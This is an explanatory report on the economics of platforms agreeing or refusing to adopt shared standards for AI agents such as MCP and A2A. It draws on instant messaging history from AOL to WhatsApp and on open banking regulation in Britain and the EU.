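# Why competing platforms do or do not agree on shared standards for AI agents

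## What a shared standard for AI agents is, and what a platform gains or loses by adopting it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as booking, buying or sending messages. To do this, it needs access to systems run by other companies, which largely decide whether to allow it. Some of these companies have agreed on common technical standards that agents and services use to exchange data and commands. Others keep agents out. Amazon, for example, has sued the maker of a shopping agent, and Meta has barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. Economists use the term "compatibility" for the ability of products from different companies to work together, and have studied it since at least the 1980s in industries such as telephones, computers and video games. Engineers and regulators more often call it "interoperability".

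A traveler might ask an assistant to book a flight with one company and a room with another, and to pay through a third. The airline publishes its fares in a form that software can query, so the assistant looks them up. This is a connection from an agent to a tool, which carries out a command and returns a result. The hotel chain runs its own booking agent, which can propose other dates or ask whether the guest would take a smaller room. This is a connection between two agents, and the exchange may last for hours. The payment service is a platform, meaning a company or service that others must go through to reach its users, data or functions. It has no interface for agents, and its terms forbid them. The assistant can hand this step back to the user or click through the payment page as a person would, which is called screen-driven access.

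The Model Context Protocol (MCP), started by the AI company Anthropic, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), started by Google, is an open standard that lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both.

Under MCP, a company with something to offer sets up a "server" that lists what an application can request, and the application's maker builds in a "client" that sends those requests. The Model Context Protocol site compares the result to a USB-C port. Most online services already had an application programming interface (API), the defined way for one program to request something from another, but each had its own. A2A covers requests that the other side has to work on. According to the project's description, agents can use it to discover each other's capabilities, agree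 on whether to exchange text, forms or media, and cooperate on long tasks. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds that an agent that loses its connection can receive updates later, and that agents can cooperate without exposing their memory or proprietary logic. The hotel's agent can therefore bargain over a room without disclosing how the chain sets its prices.

Neither protocol requires the payment service to admit the assistant. A company can adopt an open standard by running an MCP server and still admit only the assistants it has approved.

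### What a standard saves, and why there may still be several

Without a standard, somebody has to write a connector for each pairing of assistant and tool. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gave this as the reason for the project: every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Ten assistants and 1,000 tools make 10,000 pairings, hence 10,000 connectors to write and keep in repair. With one standard, each assistant and each tool implements it once, which makes 1,010 pieces of work. (The companies must still issue credentials, decide what an agent may do and test the result, so the true saving is smaller.)

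Newcomers gain most from a shared standard. An eleventh assistant would need 1,000 new connectors without the standard and a single implementation with it. Nobody would write all 10,000 connectors for the first ten assistants. The developer of a small tool would write connectors for the two or three largest assistants and ignore the rest, so the lack of a standard favours assistants that are already big. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as it connects them to more people or services.

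Firms that all want a common standard can still fail to agree on one. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016), a paper that Google helped to fund, shows this with a simple game. Three firms choose among three standards. Each firm receives $2 for every firm, itself included, that picks the same standard, plus $3 if that standard is its own favourite. If each picks its favourite, each receives $5. A firm that switches alone to another's standard receives only $4, so none switches. All three would do better by agreeing on one standard, since the firm whose favourite won would receive $9 and the other two $6 each. The paper also cites work by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner on a related problem, in which users delay adopting any standard for fear of picking the losing one, so the old technology stays in use.

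*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, October 2026) lists several agent protocols and projects besides MCP and A2A, including Agentic Resource Discovery, written by people at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face; IBM's Agent Communication Protocol; a project for agent discovery and identity that came from Cisco; and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe made for shopping. These don't all compete, because a shopping standard and a discovery standard do different jobs. But the contest over discovery is real, since, as Branscombe points out, whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services they find. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told her, "It's early, so there's a land grab".

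In Simcoe and Watson's game, if one firm commits publicly to its preferred standard, the others do best to follow. A payment of $1.01 from the first firm is also enough to persuade a second firm that would otherwise hold out. Real firms seldom pay each other cash to agree on a standard, and rely instead on free licences, test suites, developer tools and standards organisations. These methods work when every firm wants a common standard but they disagree about which one. They are much less effective when one firm prefers to have none, which Simcoe and Watson treat separately as forking.

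### Why a large firm may refuse

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, gave the usual explanation of why a firm would oppose a common standard. In their model, a buyer's willingness to pay is the sum of a basic liking for the product and an amount that rises with the number of people on the same network. Compatible products share one network, so each buyer values the total number of users across them. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, in some cases even when it leaves society worse off.

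A simplified example shows why a large platform would be reluctant to adopt a shared standard. Platform A has 80 million users and platform B has 20 million. The services are otherwise identical, and each user values a service at 10 cents a year for every million people reachable through it. Without a connection between the platforms, A is worth $8 a year to a user and B is worth $2, so A can charge up to $6 more than B before its users would prefer B. Across 80 million users, that difference is worth up to $480 million a year. If a shared standard connects the platforms, users of either can reach all 100 million people, both services are worth $10 a year, and nobody will pay extra for A.

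Suppose serving a user costs nothing and competition keeps B's price at zero. Before connection, A charges $6, and every user is left with $2 of value after paying. After connection, A is also free, and every user gets $10 of value. Users gain $800 million and A loses $480 million, for a net gain of $320 million. B earns nothing before or after, so it has no money to compensate A. Katz and Shapiro prove more generally that even firms that can pay one another freely may fail to make a worthwhile connection, because part of the benefit goes to consumers and the firms cannot collect it.

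The condition for A to agree follows. Write *a* and *b* for the two platforms' users in millions and *v* for the value of reaching a million people. The lead is *v*(*a* − *b*) per user, and A's loss is *v* × *a* × (*a* − *b*), here 0.10 × 80 × 60, or 480 (in millions of dollars). Let *G* be A's profit from any growth in total use that connection brings, *C* its additional profit on other products, *P* any payment it receives, and *K* its cost of building and policing the link. A agrees if

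*G* + *C* + *P* > *v* × *a* × (*a* − *b*) + *K*.

With *K* at zero and no payment or growth, A would have to earn an extra $4.80 on other products from each of the 100 million connected users. A company that also sells cloud computing or advertising might manage that, but one whose only product is the service probably would not. The loss shrinks quickly as the platforms get closer in size. It falls from $480 million to $55 million when they have 55 million and 45 million users, and to zero when each has 50 million.

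The example assumes that every reachable person is equally valuable, whereas Katz and Shapiro assume that each additional person adds less value than the one before. If A's 80 million already include nearly everyone a user wants to reach, the lead shrinks. The example also holds the number of users fixed, although in their model total sales are higher under full compatibility than under any partial arrangement, and *G* comes from that increase. Finally, it assumes that users don't switch platforms and that each uses only one.

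A platform can also connect badly, with slow responses or half the functions missing. If each user then counts people on the other platform at half value, A is worth $9 and B $6, and A keeps half its lead, $240 million. Crémer, Rey and Tirole (1999), in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, worked out the incentives for this among Internet backbones, the companies whose long-distance lines carry traffic between smaller providers. The quality of a link depends on both ends, so the firm that values it less sets the level. A poor link makes the Internet as a whole less attractive, which loses the larger firm customers, but it hurts the smaller rival more because the rival's customers depend more on reaching people elsewhere. Crémer and colleagues find that the larger backbone always wants a link no better than the smaller one does, and that the gap in size makes the link worse. When four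 backbones are equal in size, none has reason to degrade its links. If two of them merge, the merged firm gains nothing by degrading its links to both remaining rivals, but it may profit from degrading one and leaving the other intact. The paper discloses that all three economists had advised GTE, a competing backbone, on the merger of WorldCom and MCI that prompted the analysis.

The economist Nicholas Economides disputed the prediction for the same industry. According to the abstract of his working paper, reproduced in *Economides, on the Internet Backbone* (2005), open protocols, easy entry, very fast growth and the habit of connecting to several providers at once made it very unlikely that any backbone would profit from cutting or degrading its links. In the example, his last point holds, at least if B is free and takes no effort to join. All of A's users would then join B as well, B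 alone would reach 100 million people, and A could charge nothing extra. Crémer and colleagues argued that B would charge newcomers roughly what its own 20 million people are worth to reach, which in the example is $2, so A's users would gain nothing by joining. Which side is right depends on how easily customers can switch providers or use several at once. A developer can switch between AI models with modest effort, but a family whose relatives are all on one messaging app cannot move as easily.

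The result may also weaken over time. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) model firms that adjust prices and compatibility over many periods. When the larger firm's lead grows enough that it makes its product incompatible, the smaller firm cuts its prices and narrows the gap, which gives the larger firm a reason to make its product compatible again. This works as long as network effects are not too strong and the firms start at similar sizes, but a new AI company is much smaller than a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

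The two platforms in the example sell the same kind of service. An agent that uses a shop or a messaging app has a different relation to it, which Simcoe and Watson call vertical. The issue in a vertical relation is whether the maker of a complementary product can reach the platform's users without first getting permission. The two relations affect each other. In the antitrust case *United States v. Microsoft*, decided on appeal in 2001, the dispute was over whether Microsoft could legally worsen the Netscape browser's access to Windows. The browser mattered because it might have let the same applications run on rival systems. An agent could have a similar effect. If it sends a message through whichever app the recipient uses, or compares goods across every shop, a user of a small service has much of the reach of a user of a large one. Platform A, which would lose $6 a user by connecting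 to B, has nearly as much reason to shut out an agent that connects the two as it has to refuse the connection itself.

### Advertising, customers and blame

Besides its size, a platform may be protecting the income it earns from people browsing its site. An airline's website makes money from seat upgrades, insurance and hotel offers as well as tickets. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable fare either doesn't see these offers or isn't influenced by them. A marketplace that charges sellers for higher placement in its search results faces the same problem. Both keep the sale but lose the additional income. This loss is a further cost on the right-hand side of the condition above, and it affects small platforms as much as large ones. A payment company or wholesaler that earns its money from transaction fees has no such income to lose, and may welcome agents because they bring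 more transactions. Companies of the same size are therefore likely to respond differently to a shared standard, depending on how they make money.

Control of the customer relationship is harder to value. If the traveller always books through the assistant, its developer learns which airlines she avoids, holds her card details and decides which hotels she hears about next time. The hotel gains a booking now but may become an interchangeable entry in another company's list. So a hotel can reasonably refuse a connection that would be profitable this year.

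Platforms also have to consider security and liability. An agent using someone's password can do whatever that person can, and the site may have no reliable way to tell the user, the agent and a thief apart. More automated visitors also mean more spending on servers and fraud checks. Mistakes will happen too. If an assistant books a non-refundable fare for Tuesday when the traveller meant Thursday, the traveller may blame the assistant, and its developer may blame an ambiguous listing. The airline will probably get the first complaint whatever the cause, because its name is on the receipt.

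These concerns are real, but a refusal on security grounds protects advertising income just as well as a refusal on commercial grounds. To help judge the motive, an outsider can check whether the platform lets its own assistant do what it forbids to others, whether it lifts the ban for partners who pay, and whether it has offered a safer channel to replace the one it closed.

### Four routes to connection

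Companies and their products become connected in one of four ways, which differ in who can block the connection, who pays for it and who is responsible for any damage.

A shared standard can be voluntary. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) describes a firm's options as fighting to establish its own standard or accepting a common one and competing within it on quality and price. Firms may disagree over which they prefer, and either side may get its way. Katz and Shapiro point out that a joint standard gives a veto to every firm whose participation it needs, so when firms cannot pay one another, the standard goes through only if each of them expects to profit. They also warn that when a standard covers only part of an industry, the firms that adopt it can gain while those left outside lose sales, and the adopters have no reason to count that loss.

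A paid bilateral deal supplies the *P* in the condition above. In the model of Crémer and colleagues, when two networks can contract over the quality of their link, the smaller one generally pays the larger or covers more than its share of the investment. The resulting quality falls between what each would have chosen, and is lower the more unequal the two are. Such a contract can also assign liability clause by clause, which a technical standard does not do by itself. But each newcomer has to negotiate from the beginning, usually with less money than the firms already connected.

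A legal mandate stops a platform from refusing to connect, but it doesn't settle who pays unless it sets the price. It must cover quality as well as access, because a platform that is forced to connect can still do it badly.

The remaining route is for an AI agent to use a platform without permission, by operating its screens. Katz and Shapiro distinguish a standard, which firms adopt jointly, from an adapter, which one firm builds alone. In the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software written for IBM machines, and by the 1980s makers of video game consoles were in court over adapters that played rivals' games. Screen-driven access is also an adapter, so a newcomer can build it without anyone's consent. The platform can respond with technical blocks or a lawsuit, and no contract settles who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

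A mandate can come from two bodies of law. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law in force since November 2022, places duties on very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". A company normally qualifies if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU and the company itself passes a threshold of turnover or market value. Some of the duties require interoperability. The maker of a dominant phone operating system, for instance, must give competitors access to the features that its own services use, though it may take necessary and proportionate steps to protect security. The duties apply without proof that a particular refusal harmed competition, and fines can reach up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches. Ordinary antitrust law works case by case. An authority or a rival must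 show that the firm has market power and has abused it, and American courts in particular have been reluctant to force firms to deal with their competitors. Authorities have more leverage when a company needs their approval for something else. In 1998, the US Department of Justice and the European Commission jointly examined the merger of WorldCom and MCI, fearing that the combined firm would degrade its links to the rest of the Internet. The companies had to sell about half of their Internet assets before they could merge.

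## Instant messaging from AOL to WhatsApp

In the early summer of 1999, America Online (AOL) had practically no competitor in American instant messaging. It ran AOL Instant Messenger (AIM) and owned ICQ, an Israeli service it had bought a year earlier for $287 million. Both showed users a "buddy list" of friends who were online and let them exchange short text messages. The service was free, but people kept the program open all day, so AOL could show them advertisements, as The Christian Science Monitor's *High-stakes instant-message battle* explained that August. Analysts also saw messaging as one of the features that sold AOL's paid Internet connections, according to *The Long Battle for an Instant Messaging Standard* (Fan, 2005), a Stanford business school case.

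Microsoft released MSN Messenger in the third week of July 1999 with a built-in connection to AOL's network, which it added without asking AOL. When a user entered her AOL name and password, Messenger copied her buddy list and connected to AOL's servers as if it were AOL's own program, AIM. Microsoft paid the programmers who built Messenger, but it relied on AOL's servers to carry messages to AIM users. CBS News reported that people downloaded about 200,000 copies on the first day.

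### Blocks and fixes

AOL changed its protocol within days and shut Messenger out. *Chat Wars* (2014), an essay in the magazine *n+1* by David Auerbach, a programmer on Microsoft's team, describes what followed. AOL could refuse Messenger only if its servers could tell the program from AIM, so Auerbach compared what the two programs sent and removed the differences. AOL then changed its checks, and he began again. Often AOL broke the connection by morning and Microsoft restored it by evening. Auerbach once found a greeting from an AOL engineer, "HI. -MARK.", in the server's data. Another time, AOL exempted anyone logging on from Microsoft's headquarters, so Messenger worked for the programmers trying to repair it but failed for everyone else.

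In August AOL found a check that was much harder to imitate, based on a flaw in its own program. *America Online Exploits Bug In Own Software* (Chappell, 1999) showed that AIM set aside 256 bytes of memory for one kind of message and never checked the length of what arrived. AOL's server sent 280 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote the record of where the program should continue, so AIM ran instructions contained in the message itself. These instructions sent a reply to AOL and then returned AIM to normal work. Every old copy of AIM passed the check without an upgrade, while Messenger, which lacked the flaw, ignored the message and lost its connection.

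Accounts differ on how long Microsoft held out. Engadget's *Here's how Microsoft tried to win the early instant messaging wars* (2014) reports that the flaw produced a stalemate in August, while Fan writes that Microsoft gave up in November. Smith's *Update on the AOL buffer overflow exploit* (1999), a post to a security mailing list, suggests how both could be true. Within a few days, Microsoft updated Messenger to recognise the special message, but AOL could send different instructions at any time. To answer all of them, Messenger would have had to execute whatever AOL sent, which meant copying the security hole. Microsoft gave much the same reason for withdrawing.

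AOL described all of this as protecting its members. Speaking about a smaller service, Odigo, AOL spokeswoman Tricia Primrose said the company considered unauthorised access to be "essentially, (as) hacking", according to IT World Canada's *FCC focuses on instant messaging in merger approval*. The argument had substance, because Messenger's users were giving their AOL passwords to a competitor's software, AOL had no say in how that software handled the passwords, and a network that accepts messages from outside systems also accepts their spam.

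But AOL's conduct weakened its case. Its test ran on customers' computers, and Smith warned that a small mistake could crash them on a large scale. The version of AIM that AOL released that August still contained the flaw, and AOL denied that anything was wrong. AOL also dropped its objection for companies that took a licence, as the Internet provider EarthLink had. When Prodigy, another small service, connected in mid-1999, AOL cut it off and asked it to license AOL's software. A licence would also have let AOL impose security rules, so this does not prove a commercial motive. Microsoft didn't behave much better. Smith had first learned of the flaw in an email from "Phil Bucking" of "Bucking Consulting". The email was traced to Microsoft, which acknowledged that an employee had written it.

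Each company wanted openness in the market where it was the outsider. Microsoft wrote to AOL's president demanding open access and said it would publish its own messaging protocol, though it guarded Windows closely. At the same time, AOL was asking the courts and Congress to make cable companies open their lines to other Internet providers.

Smaller imitators did better than Microsoft. Trillian, a free program from the two-man firm Cerulean Studios, connected to the AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo networks from late 2000 without showing their advertisements. AOL began blocking it in January 2002, and Cerulean worked around each block. Microsoft did not block Trillian and warned its developers of upcoming changes. Yahoo started blocking it in September 2003, also without lasting success.

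### The condition on the AOL Time Warner merger

AOL announced in January 2000 that it would merge with the cable and media company Time Warner. The merger needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) because Time Warner's licences would change hands. Rivals that had failed to get access to AOL's servers could now complain to the FCC.

In its January 2001 order, the FCC argued, much as in the previous section's model, that a network far larger than its rivals can profit by refusing to connect to them. It added that a provider's strength in one-to-one messaging grows with the square of its number of users. In the earlier example, a service with 80 million users who each value it at $8 is worth $640 million to them in total, sixteen times the $40 million for a rival a quarter of the size.

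AOL replied that anyone could run several messaging programs at once, so no one was locked in. The FCC answered that this meant keeping several passwords and buddy lists, and that millions of people did so anyway because they badly wanted to reach each other. AOL's security argument did not persuade the FCC either, because AOL had given no details of its concerns, and Microsoft and Yahoo, which also had reputations to protect, had not raised the same concerns. At a hearing in July 2000, an AOL executive had promised the technology for connecting to other networks within twelve months, with testing to follow. Over the preceding year or so, engineers had exchanged thousands of emails on the subject at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets Internet standards, and AOL had sent eight of them.

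The FCC then imposed a narrow condition. AOL could keep its text service closed for good, but it could not offer new messaging services with streaming video, such as video calls between buddies, over its own high-speed lines until it qualified for release from the condition. The FCC chose video because AOL did not yet offer it, which would make a breach easy to spot, and because Time Warner's cables would carry it. Gerald Faulhaber, the FCC's chief economist during the review, summed up the result in *Network effects and merger analysis* as interoperability for future generations of the service but not the present one, and called it a new departure in antitrust analysis.

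AOL could free itself from the FCC's restriction on video in three ways. It could adopt a connection standard issued by the IETF or another recognised body. It could sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor before launching video, and with two more within 180 days, all on identical technical terms. Or it could show that circumstances had changed, for instance that it had not been dominant for four consecutive months. Under the first two options, AOL had to carry other providers' messages with the same quality and speed as its own, which addressed the risk that a large network would deliberately provide poor connections. The FCC left business terms to negotiation and required only good faith.

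Carlson (2001), in *IM Providers See Little Impact from FCC Rules*, reported that rival providers thought the FCC's instant messaging rules would hardly affect their own work towards a standard. Computerworld New Zealand's *Competitors say instant messaging decision little help* reported a similar view from IMUnified, a coalition that included Microsoft, Yahoo and AT&T. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the rules, arguing that networks with different designs should compete and would connect when it made commercial sense.

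AOL Time Warner asked for release in April 2003, and the FCC granted it that summer. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003), AOL's share had fallen from 100 per cent in June 1999 to 61.5 per cent in December 2000 and 58.5 per cent in February 2003. Microsoft and Yahoo had about 20 per cent each. The FCC reasoned that if the market had been tipping towards AOL, AOL's share would have risen as the market grew.

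The percentages double-count people who use two of the services. The measurement firm comScore Media Metrix estimated from a sample of households that the three services had 51.0, 19.4 and 16.8 million users in February 2003, and AOL's 58.5 per cent is its share of their sum. BellSouth, a telephone company, pointed out the double counting, citing a survey in which 20 per cent of AOL's users also had another service. On that figure, about 10 million of the rivals' 36 million users also used AOL. The FCC replied that people who use several services are not locked in to any of them, which was more or less the argument it had rejected when AOL made it two years before.

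Faulhaber and David Farber, who had been the FCC's chief technologist during the review, opposed the release. According to InternetNews' *Former FCC Officials Oppose AOL TW Petition*, they argued that AOL was keeping its own customers from more than 40 per cent of the market. They thought a firm would accept that disadvantage only if it was strong enough to hope to win the whole market. The FCC pointed out that Microsoft and Yahoo had not connected to each other either, and presumably did not each expect a monopoly. Two of the five commissioners, Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein, dissented, finding that AOL's share had only "eroded slightly". Chairman Michael Powell, who had opposed the condition in 2001, held in *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* that events had proved him right.

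The condition never produced interoperability. AOL filed its progress reports, held back video and used the third way of ending the condition. It added video calls in February 2004, well after Microsoft and Yahoo. It quietly let Odigo connect in early 2002 and ran a trial with IBM's office messaging system, but neither was a mass-market rival, and in 2005 Fan still found people switching between programs. The condition doesn't explain much of AOL's decline either, since most of the fall came before the FCC imposed it. AOL's lead eroded because a second program was free and took a few minutes to install. Economides had made the same point about customers who used several Internet backbones at once. The FCC's staff were right about video chat, which they had been mocked for foreseeing. In June 2003, Faulhaber (2003) noted that it was now popular.

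### XMPP, Google and Facebook

An open alternative was available throughout. The programmer Jeremie Miller released Jabber in 1999, and the IETF published its protocol in 2004 as XMPP, the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol. Much like email, XMPP is federated, meaning that any organisation can run a server, each user has an address made up of a name and a domain, and the servers pass messages to one another. A newcomer can join without permission and pays only for its own server.

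Google Talk launched in August 2005 using XMPP, and in January 2006 Google opened it to other XMPP servers. A Gmail user could then message someone at a university or small Internet provider that ran its own server. Google was far behind AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo in messaging, so opening its service did not put a lead at risk.

In May 2013 Google replaced Talk with Hangouts, which did not federate. Users who switched lost contact with friends on outside servers, though the older service kept running in reduced form until 2022. Earlier in 2013 Google had restricted invitations from outside servers because of spam. It also complained that no large company had joined the federated network. Larry Page, then its chief executive, said that Microsoft had just connected its own service to Google's without allowing the reverse.

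Facebook never went as far. From February 2010 people could use Facebook Chat through any program that spoke XMPP, so Trillian and similar programs could connect without imitating Facebook's own software or being blocked. But Facebook did not let outside servers connect, so people without a Facebook account could not message those with one. In April 2014 the company announced that it would end access for outside programs, and it did so the following year. WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014, used a modified version of XMPP and had never federated with other services.

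In the model, whether firms connect depends on the difference in size between them and on how much they gain from connecting. This is close to the usual summary, that firms open while they are small and close once they are large. AOL in 1999 fits the model well, and so do Microsoft and Yahoo, which were about equal in size when they announced in October 2005 that they would connect their networks. They did so in 2006. Their delay is harder to explain, since they had been about equal in size for years and had promised a common protocol through IMUnified. Perhaps nobody had much reason to hurry, because none of the three large services made a significant profit from messaging.

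Google fits less neatly because it wasn't dominant in messaging in 2013, when WhatsApp, Facebook and Skype were all strong. It did have more than 400 million Gmail accounts and a phone operating system on which it could install Hangouts. But the outside servers it connected to were tiny and the large networks had stayed away, so few of its users gained anyone to talk to. Google still had to deal with the spam and keep new features compatible with a protocol it didn't control. In the terms of the earlier condition, *G* had shrunk to almost nothing while *K* had not. A firm in that position closes its network even if it has no lead to protect.

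Facebook's interface was a different kind of opening, because losing a lead over competitors was not a factor. It let outside programs in, which gave Facebook's members more ways to use Facebook without giving any rival network access to those members. Facebook gave up some advertising and some control over design, which probably mattered more once it was moving people to its own Messenger app on phones.

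### Email

Email shows that an open network can survive the arrival of very large companies. Its basic protocol dates from 1982, and universities and companies were exchanging mail between their own servers long before a consumer service became dominant. The closed services that came later, including AOL, connected their members to Internet mail in the late 1980s and early 1990s because so many of the people their members wrote to were already outside those services. By 2001 the FCC was citing email as the example of healthy competition it hoped messaging would follow. Gmail has since grown to well over a billion users, but Google has no practical way to cut it off from other providers, since its customers would lose contact with banks, employers and everyone who uses a competing service.

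Email's openness also lets in spam. Senders need no approval, and sending another million messages costs them almost nothing, while receivers bear the expense. Security companies estimate that close to half of all email is spam. Engineers added checks that let a receiving server confirm which domain a message came from, and providers now judge senders by their record. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to pass these checks, offer one-click unsubscription and keep complaints low. People who run their own small mail servers still complain that large providers reject or hide their messages. Email remains open to anyone in principle, but a few large providers set the terms, and AOL was right that a connected network needs some way to keep bad senders out.

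### WhatsApp and Messenger under Article 7

Article 7 of the EU's Digital Markets Act covers existing text messaging, which the FCC had left alone. A gatekeeper that runs a messaging service must make its basic functions work with a competitor's service, free of charge, if the competitor asks. The European Commission designated Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023 and decided in February 2024 not to designate Apple's iMessage.

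The duties take effect in stages, starting with text messages, images, voice messages, videos and other files sent between two people. These were due in March 2024, six months after designation, although the Commission gave Messenger another six months. The same functions for groups were due in September 2025, and voice and video calls are due in September 2027. Meta must publish a reference offer with its technical details and general terms, and must meet reasonable requests within three months. Users can choose whether to be reachable from other services.

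Encryption makes connecting messaging services harder than it was in 1999. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the recipient's device can read what the sender's device encrypts. A server that translated between two incompatible systems would have to decrypt each message first. Article 7 forbids this because it requires the link to preserve the level of security that the gatekeeper gives its own users. Meta therefore requires the other service to use the Signal protocol, the encryption method already in WhatsApp, or to prove that its own method is as strong. The other service's app encrypts the message and connects to WhatsApp's servers, which pass it on without being able to read it. The other service stores encrypted photos and videos, and WhatsApp fetches them.

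Meta's design differs from email and XMPP, where any server can contact any other. Each partner must sign an agreement with Meta and vouch for the identity of its users. Meta can take further measures to protect security and privacy if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them. These rules help Meta exclude spammers, but they also give it considerable influence over how competitors build their products. The encryption protects messages only in transit, and Meta warns users that it cannot control what another company's app does with a message after delivery.

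The first connections went live in November 2025, twenty months after WhatsApp's deadline. They link WhatsApp to BirdyChat and Haiket, two little-known apps, for users in Europe who opt in. Group chats were to follow when the partners were ready. The number of people on the partner apps limits how much the link can be used, because every conversation across it includes someone on BirdyChat or Haiket. WhatsApp users whose friends are all on WhatsApp have no reason to opt in.

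Signal and the Swiss service Threema, whose participation might have made the link matter, declined to connect with WhatsApp. They object mostly to exposing the information around a message. Signal takes steps to avoid knowing who talks to whom, but a message to a WhatsApp user has to pass through Meta's servers, so Meta learns at least that the two accounts are in contact. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, has said that connecting would mean lowering Signal's privacy standards.

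Signal's refusal doesn't fit the model, in which products differ only in how many people they reach and small networks favour connection. Signal's users chose it for something other than reach, and many of them also have WhatsApp, so connecting would add few people they can't already message. Connecting might even hurt Signal, since WhatsApp users who could message Signal's users from WhatsApp would have less reason to install Signal.

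## Bank data in Britain, the EU and the United States

Budgeting, lending and payment apps first reached bank accounts much as Microsoft's Messenger had reached AOL's servers. The customer typed her bank username and password into the app, which logged in to the bank's website as her and copied the balances and transactions from the page. Bankers call this screen scraping. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) describes a typical use, a budgeting app that shows accounts at three institutions on one screen.

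Few apps wrote their own scraping software. Most bought connections from data aggregators such as Yodlee and Plaid, which maintained the logins to thousands of banks and sold the data they collected. An aggregator let an app reach many banks through one connection, as a shared standard would have.

When an app logged in with a customer's password, the bank had little evidence that the login came from an app, apart from clues such as thousands of logins from one Internet address. The password also gave most apps far more access than they needed. A lender that wanted six months of transactions could end up able to change the customer's address and, at many banks, to send money. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, complained in his 2016 letter to shareholders that outside firms took much more data than their service required and went on taking it for years.

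The apps also had complaints about scraping, which stopped working when a bank redesigned a page or began asking for a code sent to the customer's phone. A store of millions of bank passwords also attracts criminals, and customers often didn't know who held their passwords. Plaid agreed in 2021 to pay $58 million to settle a lawsuit by users who said, among other things, that its login screens looked like those of their banks. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

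Even so, scraping gave newcomers bargaining power. In late 2015 several large American banks, including JPMorgan, slowed or cut off the aggregators' traffic, and customers' budgeting apps stopped updating. JPMorgan then agreed to supply data through an API to Intuit, which owned the budgeting app Mint, in 2017 and to Plaid in 2018. The condition for connecting in the first section assumed that a platform could stay closed. A bank facing scrapers has to choose between offering an API that it controls and letting scrapers use its customers' logins, so even a reluctant bank may prefer the API.

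Banks could also try to block other companies' access to accounts by contract. German banks' standard terms forbade customers to enter their banking codes on other companies' sites, which hurt payment services such as Sofort that depended on those codes. In 2016 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that these terms broke competition law. The banks had argued that the terms protected security, but the authority did not accept that security required them.

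### Britain's order to nine banks

Britain adopted a common standard for bank data because competition between banks was weak. In August 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, finished an inquiry into retail banking, which found that only 3 per cent of personal customers and 4 per cent of business customers changed banks in a year, although an average personal customer could save £92 a year by doing so. Comparing accounts was hard because charges depended on how each customer used the account, and only the existing bank had that information. To let customers share it with other firms, a CMA order of 2017 required the nine largest providers of current accounts in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to build free APIs to a common standard, through which approved outside firms could read account data and start payments.

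The nine banks had to set up and pay for a separate body, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, to write the standard. Banks, financial technology ("fintech") firms and consumer representatives advised it, but an independent trustee, whose appointment needed the CMA's approval, could decide when they disagreed, so no bank had the veto it would have had over a voluntary standard. But concentrating power in the trustee also caused problems. In 2021 an independent review found serious failings in how the body was run, and the trustee resigned.

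The standard replaces the shared password with a permission that the customer gives at her own bank. Suppose she wants a lender to check her income. The lender's app sends her to her bank's app, where she logs in, sees which data the lender is asking for, and approves. The bank then issues the lender a token, a code that gives access only to those data and that she can cancel. The lender never sees her password. The lender also sends a digital certificate with every request, which the bank can check against a directory of approved firms. The bank therefore knows which company is asking, on whose behalf and for what, none of which it learned from scraping.

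The system opened on 13 January 2018, though five of the nine banks had extra time. Early use was low. The implementation body counted 66.8 million API requests in 2018 and nearly 6 billion in 2020. Payments rose from 320,000 to more than 4 million over the same period. The number of active users passed one million in January 2020 and 15 million in July 2025. Customers made about 224 million payments through the system in 2024, only about half of one per cent of all payments in Britain.

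The banks had not wanted to connect, and the poor quality of the early connections held the system back, as the model of degraded links between networks predicts. In the first year, many customers with a banking app on their phones had to log in through a web page to approve a connection, until the standard required banks to open the app directly. Customers also had to log in at the bank again every 90 days or the connection lapsed, and many never did. That rule came from European security law, not from the banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, changed it in 2022 so that customers could renew their consent in the outside app. The nine banks' interfaces now work more than 99 per cent of the time.

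Progress has been slower on services the order did not require. From 2022 the nine banks had to offer variable recurring payments, which let an outside firm move money within limits the customer sets once, but only for transfers between the customer's own accounts. Extending this to shops and household bills meant agreeing on a price, because the order did not oblige the banks to provide it free. The negotiations took years, and in 2025 a group of banks and fintech firms set up a company to run the scheme. AI agents will probably need something similar, since it allows software to pay within a limit without asking the customer each time.

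### The EU's right of access without a common API

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018, gave approved firms a right to access payment accounts throughout the Union. Banks could not charge for basic access or require a contract first. Britain, then a member, wrote the same right into its own law, so smaller British banks not covered by the CMA's order also had to give these firms access.

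The directive did not specify an API. Technical rules that took effect in September 2019 allowed each bank to either build a dedicated interface or let outside firms use the customer's own online banking pages, provided the firms identified themselves. A bank that built an interface also had to keep the customer pages available as a fallback unless its national regulator exempted it. The fallback was in effect licensed screen scraping, and it gave newcomers another way to reach customer data if a bank built a bad interface.

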